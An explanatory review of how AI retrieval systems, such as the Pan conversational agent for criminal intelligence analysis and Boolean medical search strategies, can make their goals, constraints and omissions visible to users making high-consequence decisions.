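# Transparency of AI information-retrieval systems in high-consequence decisions

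## What does it mean for a retrieval system to be transparent to its user?

A retrieval system is software that takes a query, searches a collection and returns records, ranked documents or a written answer. Police analysts use these systems to search crime records, medical librarians to search research literature, and lawyers to search case law. Some decisions based on the results are high-consequence, meaning that an error can cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, such as a wrongful arrest or the wrong treatment. Transparency is, roughly, how easily the user can work out where a result came from and what the search was and was not looking for.

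Much of the thinking about transparency to users comes from criminal intelligence analysis, where analysts piece together records of people, phones, vehicles and events so that police commanders can decide which leads to follow. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations*. An analyst asks a conversational agent (a program that takes questions in ordinary language) "is there a link between Person A and Person B?" and gets the reply "No link found." The analyst must then decide whether to drop Person B or keep digging. But "link" could mean that the two people appear together in a record, or that a chain of acquaintances, addresses and phone calls connects them. If the analyst meant the chain and the software looked only for a shared record, the reply is correct but misleading. The analyst may also have to explain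 the method, as well as the conclusion, in court.

### Between the question and the answer

Retrieval systems differ a good deal inside, but most of them go through some version of six stages.

1. The software interprets the question. It picks out the names, numbers and places, and matches the rest of the wording to a kind of request that it can handle. "Link" acquires its meaning here. The user usually sees nothing of this, or at most an echo of the question.
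2. It selects a search method. Crime records often form a network, with people and phones as points and their dealings as lines between them. The method might be to look for direct connections only, to find the shortest chain between two points, or to find points that resemble each other. Few interfaces name the method.
3. It searches a collection. One analyst told Hepenstal and colleagues about starting a kidnapping case by putting the victim's name through every database to hand, from custody records to stop-and-search reports. Someone who does that manually knows which databases they opened. Someone who types the name into a single box often doesn't.
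4. It filters the matches, dropping records that fall outside a date range, say, or below a threshold of similarity. Users see the filters that they set themselves and seldom the built-in ones.
5. It ranks what remains and cuts the list off somewhere. The order is visible. The reasons for it mostly are not, and whatever fell below the cut-off has vanished.
6. It composes the answer, which may be a count, a list, a sentence or a page of prose. The user sees all of this stage, and in many products sees only this stage.

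A search returns the same "No link found" result whether the software failed to match a variant spelling of Person B's name, the relevant record sits in a database outside the search, or there is no connection.

Users also want to know different things at different stages. Hepenstal and colleagues showed scripted exchanges with an imaginary agent to four intelligence analysts, each with more than ten years of operational experience. The analysts wanted enough detail about the names the software extracted to be sure it had the right person. They also wanted to know where the data came from, how current it was, how the search worked and what it had left out. With only four participants and no working system, the study gives just a rough picture of what analysts need, but it is some evidence against a single all-purpose "explain" button.

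### Three designs

In the simplest conversational agents, a developer writes a fixed list of "intentions", such as booking a flight, and the software matches each question to one of them and runs the code attached to it. When the agent sits on top of a database, that code produces a formal query. The list constrains the user, because a question that matches no intention gets no proper answer, and the search methods behind the list add further constraints. In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) graded the searches of Pan, a prototype agent for investigations, by how hard a user would find it to recognise what the software was doing. "What vehicles are owned by Person A?" triggers a search for direct ties, and the search pattern never changes. "What vehicles are connected to Person A?" triggers a search for the shortest path, up to three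 steps away, so the pattern varies with the data while the rule stays fixed. The slight difference in wording between these two questions therefore changes what the answer can contain. In a search for similar people or things, both the pattern and the rules for grouping depend on the input.

Document search can use exact matching or ranking. In exact matching, the searcher writes a Boolean query, which joins terms with AND, OR and NOT, and the system returns exactly the documents that satisfy it. In ranking, the system scores documents by how well they seem to fit the query and lists the highest-scoring first. In *Search Strategy Formulation for Systematic Reviews*, MacFarlane, Russell-Rose and Shokraneh (2021) describe how Boolean search persists in medicine, where reviewers need high recall (the share of all relevant items that the search finds) because clinical guidance may depend on the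 results. They cite the information scientist Birger Hjørland, who argues that Boolean search gives searchers more control and transparency than ranking does.

A searcher can read every word of a query and still not know what it does. MacFarlane and colleagues reproduce a published search strategy on protein supplements for children with chronic disease. All 33 numbered lines are visible, but many only combine earlier lines by number, and working out what the strategy finds is slow. Even experts make mistakes in such strategies. MacFarlane and colleagues cite a study in which as many as 90% of published strategies for the medical database MEDLINE contained at least one error.

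In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches documents and a language model composes an answer from them. In more elaborate versions, the model acts as an agent that runs many searches for one question, writing a new query after processing each set of results until it stops. The user typically receives fluent prose with links to the cited sources, but these links don't show which queries the agent ran, what it fetched but didn't use, or why it stopped when it did. Each of those steps can narrow the search, and by the third or fourth query the wording may have drifted from the user's question.

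### The definition of 2019

Hepenstal, Kodagoda and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic transparency of conversational agents*, proposed a framework for defence intelligence analysis that later work in this area has kept using. The framework defines transparency as the ease with which a user can both explain a system's results and inspect and verify its goals and constraints within context.

The word "ease" makes transparency a matter of degree, so the 33-line query is not very transparent even though nobody has hidden it. The user must also be able to explain the result themselves, which is a higher bar than having software print an explanation. This suits a profession whose members answer for their analysis in court. A goal is what the system is set to find or optimise for a given question. A constraint is a limit on what it can find or return, such as a maximum number of steps or a missing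 database. Inspecting goals and constraints means reading them, but verifying them is more complicated and is discussed below.

According to the doctoral thesis *Designing a Transparent Conversational System for Intelligence Analysis*, the 2019 framework built on an earlier one from VALCRI, an EU-funded project on analysis software for criminal intelligence. Working in that project, Paudyal and Wong (2018) described the opposite of transparency in *Algorithmic opacity*, where people cannot see a computation well enough to find out for themselves how it reached its conclusions. Their remedy was to map what the software's functions do in relation to ethical goals. The 2019 framework's practice of tying functions to goals probably comes from that project.

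The framework has four elements, and "No link found" can illustrate each of them.

- Explainability concerns how the system arrived at its result. Here the account might be that the software looked for records naming both people and found none.
- Interpretability concerns whether this user can make sense of the explanation. In the scripted exchanges of 2021 the agent gave a confidence of 0.92 that it had matched the question to the right kind of request. Analysts found the figure confusing, and took it for a statement about the reliability of the data.
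- Visibility concerns the functions that the system ran, each mapped to its goal and its constraints. The function might be "find direct ties", the goal to confirm whether two people have dealings with each other, and the constraint that anyone further away drops out.
- Context covers the use and the user, including the user's mental model, which is their working picture of how the system behaves. A limit to direct ties does no harm when the analyst wants to know who phoned whom. It does a lot of harm when the analyst suspects a go-between.

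Hepenstal and colleagues do not ask all this of every system. In 2021 they set aside home assistants that play music or plan someone's day, and noted without much alarm that Google Assistant answered with a joke when a user asked why it had given a response. They reasoned that a wrong response from such an assistant does little harm and that the user can easily check it against what they wanted, as when someone asks for one song and hears another.

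Neither reason for the exemption applies to an investigation tool. The harm an error can do is obvious. The difficulty of checking is easier to overlook and may matter more. An analyst asks about a link because they don't know whether there is one, so they have nothing to compare the answer with. A negative answer is the hardest to check because it comes with no record to open and read. Because the exemption rests on these two reasons, it applies to particular uses rather than to the technology. Neither reason applies when someone asks the same home assistant whether two medicines are safe together.

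### Two checks inside "verify"

In 2021 Hepenstal and colleagues wrote that the analyst needs to know that their "mental model and intended goal matches the underlying system processes and system goal." It helps to treat this as two separate checks, one comparing the analyst's mental model with the system's processes and the other comparing the analyst's goal with the system's goal.

One way a retrieval system can be transparent is by letting users check whether it searched for what they meant. The system shows what it looked for, and the user compares that with what they intended. For example, an analyst who wanted a chain of contacts but reads "direct ties only" can see the mismatch and ask again. This check requires only a legible statement of the search and a user who knows their own purpose.

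The other check is whether the statement matches the system's behaviour, for example whether the search actually stopped at direct ties, or covered the custody records as stated on the screen. Reading the statement more carefully cannot settle this, so the user, or someone acting for them, needs independent evidence from a test question with a known answer, a log of the queries, or the code.

A Boolean query can be easy to read and still mislead a searcher about what the system will do. MacFarlane and colleagues point out that NEAR/5 allows at most five words between two search terms in the database Web of Science, but at most four in the medical database Embase. A searcher who wants to allow up to five words and copies the expression from Web of Science into Embase will think the query is correct, but the search may miss relevant papers that have exactly five words between the terms.

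If a system accurately states a goal the user doesn't want, the user can discover the problem by inspecting that statement. It is worse if the system states the goal the user wants but doesn't act on it, because inspection then falsely reassures the user. Most of what Hepenstal and colleagues say about verification concerns intention. This is partly justified because each description in their prototype belongs to a specific module of code, so a developer can compare the two. When a language model writes both the answer and the description, the link between the description and what the software does is much weaker.

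### Neighbouring terms

Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, complained that writers in the field use its terms interchangeably and confuse one another. Transparency is used as inconsistently as any of these terms. MacFarlane and colleagues define it as information on how a method works, and explainability as information on why the method produced a given result. Hepenstal and colleagues include the explanation of results in transparency. The disagreement is more about labels than substance, but it will confuse readers who move between the two literatures.

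Outside the 2019 framework, interpretability usually means that a person can follow how a model works. A retrieval system can be transparent to its user without being interpretable in this sense. The four analysts of 2021 showed little interest in the classifier that sorted their questions, beyond wanting to know how to phrase a question and what colleagues had asked before. In *More Than "Means to an End"*, Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026) found something similar in two AI data-analysis systems for medicine. Readable queries and written definitions of concepts helped users reason about their analytical choices and refine their questions, although other parts of the process stayed opaque. In a philosophical paper, *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) object to treating after-the-fact interpretation of single decisions as the whole of explanation. They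 would explain an algorithm as something that people designed to serve particular goals, which is similar to the second half of the 2019 definition.

Provenance is the history of an item: which database it came from, who entered it, and how it was processed. Analysts need this information, and a transparent system will normally supply it. But provenance covers only the items that the search found, so an answer can have a complete provenance trail even when the search missed many relevant records.

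Public disclosure has a different audience. Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) covers algorithms in city government, where private contractors may refuse to give details of their systems or access to the code. Some writers want openness there so that outsiders can verify that the systems cause no harm and stay within the law. Published source code is of little use to an analyst in the middle of a kidnapping inquiry, and a police tool could be fully transparent to its analysts while closed to everyone else. *Transparency of What?*, an undated proposal, classifies transparency by its object: an algorithm's uses and goals, its data, its model or its individual decisions. It places most explainable-AI methods under model or decisions. The constraints of a retrieval system do not fit neatly under any one of these headings, because a missing database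 concerns the data while a three-step limit concerns how the search works.

*Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019), which starts from data protection law, separates prospective transparency, which tells people in general terms how a system works before they rely on it, from retrospective transparency, which shows how and why it reached a particular decision. It classes inspection as retrospective. That seems too narrow for a retrieval system, because users need to know about its goals and constraints both before and after it answers. Before typing a query, they need to know which databases the software covers and which questions it cannot handle. One of the analysts interviewed for the 2021 paper wanted to understand "when and where to use" the tool. But users can learn how the software interpreted the word "link" in a particular query only after it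 has processed that query.

The analysts in those interviews seemed content to get explanations after the result. Advance information has a further weakness in systems that learn from use, because the same question may trigger different processes next month, making the description given on the training day inaccurate. An analyst who has to defend a search in court needs to know the goals and constraints that applied on the day of the search.

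## Why is explaining a result not enough?

An analyst and the software may agree that a "link" between Person A and Person B means any chain of people, phones, addresses and events that connects them. The reply "No link found" can still mislead the analyst, because the software may follow a chain for only a limited number of steps. Hepenstal and colleagues describe a prototype, Pan, that stops at three steps.

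### Four steps apart

Imagine that Person A often phones Person C. C shares a flat with D, D works for E, and the police once arrested E together with Person B. The crime records contain all four facts, which make a chain:

A – C – D – E – B

The software starts at A and moves to C, then D, then E. It stops there after three steps, one short of B, and returns "No link found."

The software searched only for paths of three steps or fewer between A and B, and the shortest path has four. Its reply that it found no path is correct within that limit, but the analyst will probably conclude, wrongly, that no path of any length exists.

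Suppose the analyst now asks for an explanation. Hepenstal and colleagues quote Preece and colleagues, who wrote that an explanation could be "a summary of some reasoning or provenance for facts". This works well for a positive answer. Pan can draw the people, phones and events behind its answer as a network, and the analyst can click through to the details. "No link found" has no such facts behind it. A picture of the data could show at most A and B as two separate dots, and two complete strangers would look the same. The records about C, D and E are in the database, but the search never connected them to B, so an account of the returned data can't include the chain.

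A line stating the constraint, such as "I looked for the shortest path, up to three steps", is much more useful here. The analyst still won't know that A and B are linked, but will know that the search ruled out only paths of up to three steps. They can then work outwards from A. If they ask the same question about C and B, the software will find the path, because C is only three steps from B. One analyst did something similar in a later experiment with Pan. They first took a failed search to mean that there were no paths, then read the description of the search, remarked "but it is only looking at three", and decided to explore one suspect's contacts instead.

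The stated limit of three steps also needs explaining, because it helps users only if they know what counts as a step. Pan's network showed a person's participation in an event as a separate point, so two readers of the same picture could count the steps differently.

Someone who sets out to explain a result will usually start from the result and work back to the records or words that produced it. A limit on the search is not among those records, so it will appear on the screen only if a designer decides to put it there. The line between explaining a result and stating a constraint isn't sharp, though, and a good explanation would mention the limit when it is part of the reason the software found nothing.

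### What the search left out

A search can return irrelevant records or miss relevant ones. Explanations of results are good for catching the first kind of error. An analyst who opens the supporting record and sees that it concerns a different man with the same name can discard it. But explanations, like provenance, cover only what the search found, so they can't show what it missed. This includes methods that explain a ranking by highlighting influential words, when they start from a document already on the list.

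Positive answers also have omissions. Hepenstal and colleagues give the example of asking Pan "who is linked to IDMOB3?", where IDMOB3 is a mobile phone. Pan returns the name of a woman, Susan Leech, and displays the evidence. It searches only for people who took part directly in an activity with the phone, so it misses, for instance, a partner who lives in the same household. The explanation can be a complete and correct account of the answer even though the answer omits a plausible user of the phone. A search for the single shortest path has a similar weakness. It may return a trivial connection between two people through a shared address and miss a more important one, a step longer, through a criminal group.

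How serious an omission is depends on what the search is for. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) warn in *What are you thinking?* that an analyst who misunderstands a search could send resources to the wrong location or fail to find a vulnerable victim. In other searches, wrongly including a result may be the more serious error. If the police compare a suspect's photograph with a database of offenders, a false match could put an innocent person under suspicion, and it would help to know which facial features produced the match. The 2021 paper points out that even then the analyst needs to know whether the photograph was good enough for the method, which is a constraint on the search.

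Investigators are also less likely to notice an omission than a false match. They may discover a false match when they look into the person it names, but a missing link gives them nothing to look into. Hepenstal and colleagues describe how analysts, who have no time to question everything, work within what they believe is the "scope" of the case and frame their questions to fit it. An analyst who already doubts that Person B is connected to the case will see "No link found" as confirmation and have little reason to ask again.

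### What four analysts wanted to know

The best direct evidence that analysts actually care about constraints comes from four interviews about scripted exchanges, which Hepenstal and colleagues first reported in 2020. Each interview took about an hour, and the researchers had invented the data and written the replies by hand.

They wrote the replies in two versions. In the published exchange, the question is whether any suspects are connected to a man called James White. The data-only reply names Frank Howes and Paul Keen, states that both were suspects in an assault on White, and gives a "concept match confidence" of 0.92. The fuller reply includes all this and adds two sentences about the process. These explain that the software is looking for a path between White and suspects, and that it will not consider more complex connections because it looks for single shortest paths.

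All four analysts saw both versions, two in each order. The interviewer asked them what they would need to understand about a single output and about the whole system, what had helped, what was missing and which version they preferred. The versions served as prompts for discussion, and the researchers weren't trying to measure the difference between them.

A single researcher took notes, divided them into 114 statements, with 24 to 34 from each analyst, and sorted these by the part of the software that they concerned and by the kind of need that they expressed. The sorting produced five kinds of need:

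- Clarification is finding out what something means, such as a data field, a measure or a search method.
- Continuation is getting information that helps with the next step of the investigation.
- Exploration means going further into the source documents, the neighbouring records or the search process.
- Justification covers the reasons for the answer and for the method.
- Verification means checking that the software has the right person and the right question, that the data are reliable, and what effect the constraints have had.

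The table gives the number of analysts, out of four, who expressed each need. It leaves out needs that only one analyst expressed.

| Part of the software | Needs and number of analysts |
|---|---|
| Matching the question to a kind of request | Clarification 3, continuation 2 |
| Names and other details taken from the question | Clarification and verification, counted together, 3 |
| Underlying data | Clarification 3 |
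| Reply | Clarification 4, justification 4, exploration 2 |
| Search processes | Continuation 4, verification 4, clarification 3, exploration 2, justification 2 |

All four analysts wanted the reply to come with its supporting evidence, so the interviews don't support dropping explanations of results. But all four also wanted to verify the search processes, the only part of the software for which the analysts expressed all five kinds of need. One analyst said, "I am concerned that info is missing because of search criteria," a concern that could also apply to the example of Persons A and B. The 2021 paper cites three of the four analysts on constraints, including questions that the agent could not answer and information that the process had omitted.

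The analysts misread the confidence score of 0.92 as a rating of the data, so it did more harm than good. Hepenstal and colleagues attribute this to professional vocabulary, since intelligence analysts typically use "confidence" for the reliability of information. The mistake would be worse with a negative answer. A score of 0.92 next to "No link found" looks like near-certainty that A and B have no link, but it means only that the software probably understood the question. The researchers left the score out of Pan and instead displayed the names that the software had extracted.

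Four interviews can reveal needs that designers had not thought of, and a need that all four analysts express is unlikely to be one person's quirk. But the interviews can't show how common a need is in the profession or which need matters most. The table shows how many people raised a point, not how much they cared about it. Only one person coded the statements, so nobody checked whether another coder would have sorted them the same way. The researchers had also proposed the framework that the findings support.

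The interviews were also limited by their use of hand-made replies. The analysts commented on questions someone else had chosen, in a case they didn't have to solve. Hepenstal and colleagues acknowledge that a system is difficult to assess without using it in a realistic scenario, and that analysts who reported understanding the replies may not have understood them. The interviews therefore show what experienced analysts think they would need, and the researchers built a working prototype partly to address this limitation.

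The fuller replies may also have prompted the interview comments on constraints. All three that the 2021 paper cites come from the part of the interview about those replies, which had just mentioned a constraint. The experiment with ten analysts showed a similar pattern. When asked what they would need to know about the whole system, those who had seen descriptions of the search asked about its limits and what it had missed, while those who had seen only the data asked about the data. Perhaps analysts don't think to ask about limits until they have seen some, which would be a good reason to display them. It is also a reason not to treat the interviews as evidence that people would ask for this information unprompted.

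### What 400 other people chose

A much larger survey, reported in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It covered 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders who develop it or put it into products, and 56 policymakers or advisers on AI policy. The researchers recruited 290 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 110 through professional networks. Respondents lived in 27 countries, but about two-thirds were in the United States or South Africa.

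All respondents first considered a low-stakes scenario, asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is. Each group then considered a different higher-stakes scenario. End-users asked about the causes of a headache lasting more than four hours, policymakers asked about current standards on AI transparency, and builders compared models for a customer chatbot. The table covers five of the thirteen features offered and shows how many respondents placed each among the three most useful.

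| Feature | North pole (everyone) | Headache (end-users) | AI standards (policymakers) | Choice of model (builders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 64% | 74% | 73% | 43% |
| Explanation | 74% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| Confidence label | 48% | 39% | 45% | 48% |
| Limits on use | 14% | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Instructions given to the model | 17% | 9% | 18% | Not offered |

Sources, explanations and confidence labels were popular at both low and high stakes, and a focus group of end-users also favoured them. Limits on use became much more popular as the stakes rose. Only 12% of end-users chose them for the low-stakes question about the north pole, but 44% did for the high-stakes question about a headache, where they ranked ahead of confidence labels.

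These respondents liked confidence labels, which the analysts found misleading, and most of them preferred sources and explanations to limits. Part of the difference may be that analysts have to defend their methods in court and most chatbot users don't. But in the survey, a respondent's role made less difference than one might expect. When everyone had the north pole question, the groups differed clearly only on sources, which 72% of end-users chose, against 55% of policymakers and 48% of builders. The survey had no group of people who search records for a living and are accountable for what they miss, so it can't rule out that such people have different needs.

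The task better explains which features people chose. The same end-users who mostly ignored limits for the north pole question wanted them for the headache question. High stakes alone don't seem to produce this change, because policymakers chose much the same features for their supposedly high-stakes question as for the north pole. Smith and colleagues conclude that the structure of the task matters as well as the stakes. None of their tasks resembled the search for Person B. A good source can settle where the north pole is. The headache reply listed causes that people could check, though it might have left out the important one. Nobody had to judge a reply of "nothing found", which has no source to cite.

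The wording of the options probably matters most. In the survey, "limits" meant limits on permitted use. The headache version stated that the system was for general information, not diagnosis or treatment, and told the user to consult a medical professional. This sensible advice doesn't tell the user where the search stopped. The "explanation" option included some of the constraints on the search. For the north pole, it described how the system reviewed several sources and chose the one with the strongest scientific consensus, then warned that the data went up to 2024 and might be out of date. The 74% who chose "explanation" may have wanted the reasons, the cut-off date or both, and the survey results don't show which.

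The two confidence figures also measure different things. The survey's label, "I am 96% confident that this answer is correct", described the answer, which is what the analysts wrongly thought their 0.92 described. The end-users were therefore choosing a kind of label that the analysts had never been shown. End-users also had the largest gap between how important they considered confidence labels and how many said their AI tool had them. The gap was 55 points, against 29 among builders and 30 among policymakers. Smith and colleagues calculated it by rescaling importance ratings to 0–100 and subtracting the percentage of people who said their tool had the feature, excluding those who didn't know.

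One result counts against the idea that ordinary users would welcome a statement of goals and constraints. Only 9% of end-users placed the model's instructions, the option closest to a stated goal, in their top three. In the headache scenario, those instructions were to give factual answers unless the model's confidence fell below 90%. But the option also sent users to a link for the rest of the instructions, which is more work than reading that a search stopped after three steps.

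## How can a system be built to show its goals and constraints?

To display a limit such as "up to three steps" beside an answer, developers have to know which searches the software can run, where each one stops, and which one a given question triggers. Hepenstal and colleagues designed Pan around this problem. They divided the software into small functions, wrote a description of each, and let the analyst see the descriptions of the functions Pan used.

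### From interviews to functions

The functions came from interviews with four analysts, three with a background in policing and one in defence intelligence. A different four analysts later commented on the scripted exchanges. Hepenstal and colleagues used the critical decision method, in which an expert recounts one memorable case from start to finish. Each analyst sketched a timeline of an investigation, and the interviewer then went back over the critical moments, asking what the analyst had noticed, wanted to know and done next.

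The researchers then turned the transcripts into questions to ask a conversational agent. One analyst described a kidnapping in which a witness saw a man they knew to be vulnerable being bundled into a car and called the police. The researchers derived the questions "Who lives at Location 1?" and "Does Person 1 have vulnerability markers?" from this account.

The researchers ended up with 658 questions. Each interview lasted an hour, so the analysts would have had to mention nearly three questions a minute to supply them all. The researchers must therefore have worded most of them. In 2023 Hepenstal and colleagues described the questions as inferred from the analysts' statements. In their 2020 paper, where they reported over 500, they called them "akin to" those analysts had described. The questions probably give a fair picture of what analysts look for, but are a less reliable guide to how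 analysts would phrase it.

The researchers broke the questions into parts using the recognition-primed decision model, a theory of how experienced people decide quickly. The model came from a study of fire commanders. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein found evidence in fewer than 12% of cases that the commanders had compared two or more options. In over 80%, they recognised the situation as typical and chose the action that usually goes with it.

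Recognition in this model has four aspects. Cues are the details that matter in the situation, and goals are what the person can reasonably hope to achieve. Expectancies are what should prove true if the person has read the situation correctly. Actions are the usual next steps. Hepenstal and colleagues added the reason for asking and how the analyst would use the answer.

The table shows how they applied this to two similar questions. The first column of answers describes an analyst's thinking in the kidnapping case, and the second gives the general functions that software would need.

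| Aspect | "Does the victim have any previous convictions?" | "Has [victim name] been reported in any activity?" |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | The victim's name | Pass on the name and the activity |
| Goal | Find convictions | Present a confirmation |
| Expectancy | Someone has targeted the victim before | The details and the pattern exist in the data |
| Action | Search for convictions directly linked to the name | Search for directly connected information |
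| Why? | Understand past offending or victimisation | Retrieve a list to explore further |
| What for? | Assess the risk and set priorities | Find new lines of inquiry |

Each general function became a module of code that writes part of a database query or processes the results. The modules can be reused because many questions differ only in their cues. For example, "How many vehicles have travelled to the victim's address?" and "How many times has this number called the suspect's phone?" use the same functions with different details.

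The software version of the expectancy row leaves out part of the analyst's thinking. The analyst's expectancy was a hunch about the case that a surprising result could have overturned. The software's expectancy is only that the relevant data exist, and it is the same for every question. So although Pan borrows the vocabulary of expert recognition, its searches differ mainly in their goals and actions.

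### Grouping questions by the functions they share

The researchers still had to group hundreds of questions into a manageable number of request types. They used formal concept analysis, a mathematical method of grouping things by shared properties. Wille introduced the method, according to *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021). It starts from a table showing which objects have which attributes. In Pan, the objects are questions and the attributes are functions.

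The method uses two operations, which *FCA2VEC* (2019) defines for any objects and attributes. Applied to Pan, they are:

- For a set of questions X, X′ is the set of functions that all the questions in X share.
- For a set of functions Y, Y′ is the set of questions that have all the functions in Y.

Let G be the set of all questions, M the set of all functions, and I the set of pairs (g, m) in which question g has function m. Then:

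X′ = {m ∈ M : (g, m) ∈ I for every g ∈ X}

Y′ = {g ∈ G : (g, m) ∈ I for every m ∈ Y}

A formal concept is a pair (X, Y) for which X′ = Y and Y′ = X. This means Y contains everything the questions in X have in common, and no question outside X has all of Y.

A simplified example has four questions and six functions. The cue function, "details", passes on names and other specifics, and the expectancy is "data exist". The goals are a count and a confirmation, and the actions are a direct search and a shortest-path search.

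| Question | Details | Data exist | Count | Confirmation | Direct search | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many vehicles are in the network? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| 2. How many calls involved this phone? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| 3. Has James White been reported in any activity? | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 4. Is Paul Richards connected to DGX Bodywork? | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |

If X contains only question 1, then X′ = {details, data exist, count, direct search}. If Y is this set of four functions, then Y′ = {1, 2}, because questions 1 and 2 both have all four. Y′ is larger than X, so question 1 does not form a concept by itself, but questions 1 and 2 together do.

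Questions 1 and 3 share {details, data exist, direct search}, and question 2 has those functions too, so all three belong to one concept. That concept has no goal, so it could be used to run a search but doesn't specify what kind of answer to give. Hepenstal and colleagues call a concept complete only if it has a function for every aspect of the decision model. Counting just the four aspects in this example, the table has three complete concepts: questions 1 and 2 together, question 3, and question 4.

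The concepts form a hierarchy, called a lattice, in which one concept sits below another if its questions are a subset of the other's. Question 3's concept sits below both the concept for questions that use a direct search and the concept for questions 3 and 4, which ask for a confirmation. Readers can follow these links to see which kinds of request are closely related and which function separates them.

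Grouping the table's identical rows would have produced the same three complete concepts without any mathematics, but the lattice also shows how the concepts relate and what is missing. No question in the table combines a count with a shortest-path search, so {count, shortest path}′ is empty. Someone who asks "How many people lie on the path between Paul Richards and DGX Bodywork?" has therefore found a limit of the system. Adding that question as a fifth row, using existing functions, creates a fourth complete concept.

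When Hepenstal and colleagues first built Pan, their full set of questions produced ten complete concepts. Grouping the questions also made it easier to train software to recognise requests, because the software only had to choose among ten labels instead of learning how to handle each question separately.

### One question through Pan

An analyst might type "who is linked to IDMOB3?", the question about a mobile phone that led to Susan Leech. As the analyst types, Pan picks out the people, phones and other items it recognises and, where possible, displays an identifier for each. Susan Leech's identifier is "IDSusanLeech", which helps the analyst check that Pan has the right person.

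When the analyst submits the question, Pan replaces the specifics with general terms. For example, "What vehicles are owned by James White?" becomes "what class are relation instance?" A text classifier then matches the wording to one of the ten concepts. It uses InferSent, a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers a computer can compare.

The chosen concept determines which functions run. Together they generate a query in SPARQL (a language for querying networks of data), process the results and generate a short reply.

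Clicking a light-bulb icon opens a panel that describes how Pan handled the question. It lists the cues Pan extracted and describes each function and its limits. For this question the action is "retrieve direct information", so an analyst who expected Pan to include Leech's partner can see why it didn't.

The panel also shows similar concepts, which are either ones the classifier rated as likely matches or ones near the chosen concept in the lattice. It highlights the functions that differ and gives questions that would trigger them. This partly addresses the complaint of an analyst in the earlier interviews who wanted to know the right way to ask.

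If the analyst confirms that the concept answers the question, Pan adds the question to its training data and retrains the classifier. If no concept fits, the analyst can open the lattice, pick functions from drop-down lists and preview the new concept those functions would create. This second feature is only a proof of concept. Hepenstal and colleagues left it out of their experiment with Pan and said the display needed more development and testing. Both features depend on the analyst's care, since someone who approves a wrong match without reading the panel would teach the classifier a mistake.

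### How well the matching works

The panel is most useful when the classifier usually picks a suitable concept. Hepenstal and colleagues held out 20% of their 658 questions, about 132, as a test. The classifier got over 99% of these right, so it made at most one mistake.

The test was easier than real use would be. Pan replaces names and objects with general terms, which makes many questions nearly identical, so a test question may closely resemble several that the classifier trained on. The researchers had also inferred all the questions themselves, and a tired analyst typing in a hurry might phrase things differently. In the later experiment, ten analysts asked an average of 14 questions each. Those questions would have made a more realistic test, but the published accuracy figure isn't based on them.

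The concepts also varied in size. A rare concept might have had only a handful of test questions, and a classifier can score well overall by handling common requests correctly. Hepenstal and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but consider the classifier good enough for their experiment because it could correctly recognise and trigger all ten concepts. That seems reasonable for a prototype, though 99% shouldn't be read as the accuracy of a working police system.

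Better classification wouldn't remove the need for the panel in any case, as Hepenstal and colleagues point out, because "linked" would still be ambiguous.

The researchers had considered other designs, including software that would translate a question directly into SPARQL and free analysts from a fixed list of requests. But some requests need several processing steps in addition to a query, and the researchers saw no clear way to show how such a translator had resolved an ambiguous word. They made Pan less flexible so that each part of the search would have a description.

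### An older transparent design

Medical searchers have made their searches visible for much longer by writing them out in full. In the usual method, as MacFarlane and colleagues describe it, the searcher divides a review's question into concepts, collects terms for each, and joins alternative terms with OR and the resulting groups with AND. The searcher then tests the strategy, shows it to colleagues, and translates it for other databases before reporting it with the review.

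The 33-line strategy on protein supplements for children with chronic disease follows this pattern:

| Lines | What they do |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Find clinical trials and remove those indexed as animal studies only |
| 11–17 | Find records about children and adolescents |
| 18–22 | Find records about nutrition, dietary proteins and supplements |
| 23–31 | Find records about newborns, excess weight, eating disorders, athletes, sport, pregnancy and viruses |
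| 32–33 | Keep records found by lines 10, 17 and 22, then remove any found by line 31 |

The search strategy excludes a trial of supplements for children with HIV, a chronic disease, if the trial's abstract contains the words "human immunodeficiency virus". Those words match the term "virus$" in line 30, where the dollar sign stands for any ending. Line 31 combines line 30 with the other unwanted topics, and line 33 removes the trial from the results. The reviewers may have intended this, but the strategy gives no reason for excluding viruses, and a reader can discover the exclusion only by tracing a term through three lines.

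To understand a strategy like this, a reader has to keep several intermediate sets of records in mind and imagine what is in each. The layout makes this harder because the lines that define a group look much like the lines that combine groups. A longer strategy may run to several pages.

The line numbers themselves can cause mistakes. If someone inserts a line near the top and doesn't update every later reference, the strategy may combine the wrong sets and still run. MacFarlane and colleagues also list missing synonyms, spelling mistakes, wrong subject headings, and OR where the searcher needed AND. They cite an investigation of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of health care. Of the reviews investigated, 73% had a faulty search design and 53% had errors that limited the accuracy of the search. Publishing every line clearly doesn't ensure that anyone will notice a mistake.

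The reporting rules deal mainly with completeness. Under PRISMA-S, a 16-item checklist from 2021, reviewers should report the full strategy for each database exactly as they ran it, along with any limits and filters and the date of the last search. Another searcher can then check the search and try to repeat it. But reviewers can meet the requirement by pasting in all 33 lines, even if they are hard to follow.

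MacFarlane and colleagues report that reviewers don't always publish their search strategies, that they usually don't document the trial and error behind them, and that no central repository collects them. A guideline called PRESS helps colleagues check a strategy, but many of its questions are open-ended and have subjective answers. The check needs to happen early because revising a strategy after publication can be very expensive.

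The Boolean strategy is the instruction that the database runs, so there is no separate description that could be out of date, although two databases may interpret the same operator differently. Pan's panel is far quicker to read, but its text is separate from the code and could become out of date. Reviewers have time to spend an afternoon on a search strategy because a full systematic review takes 67 weeks on average, but an analyst searching for a kidnapping victim needs something faster to read.

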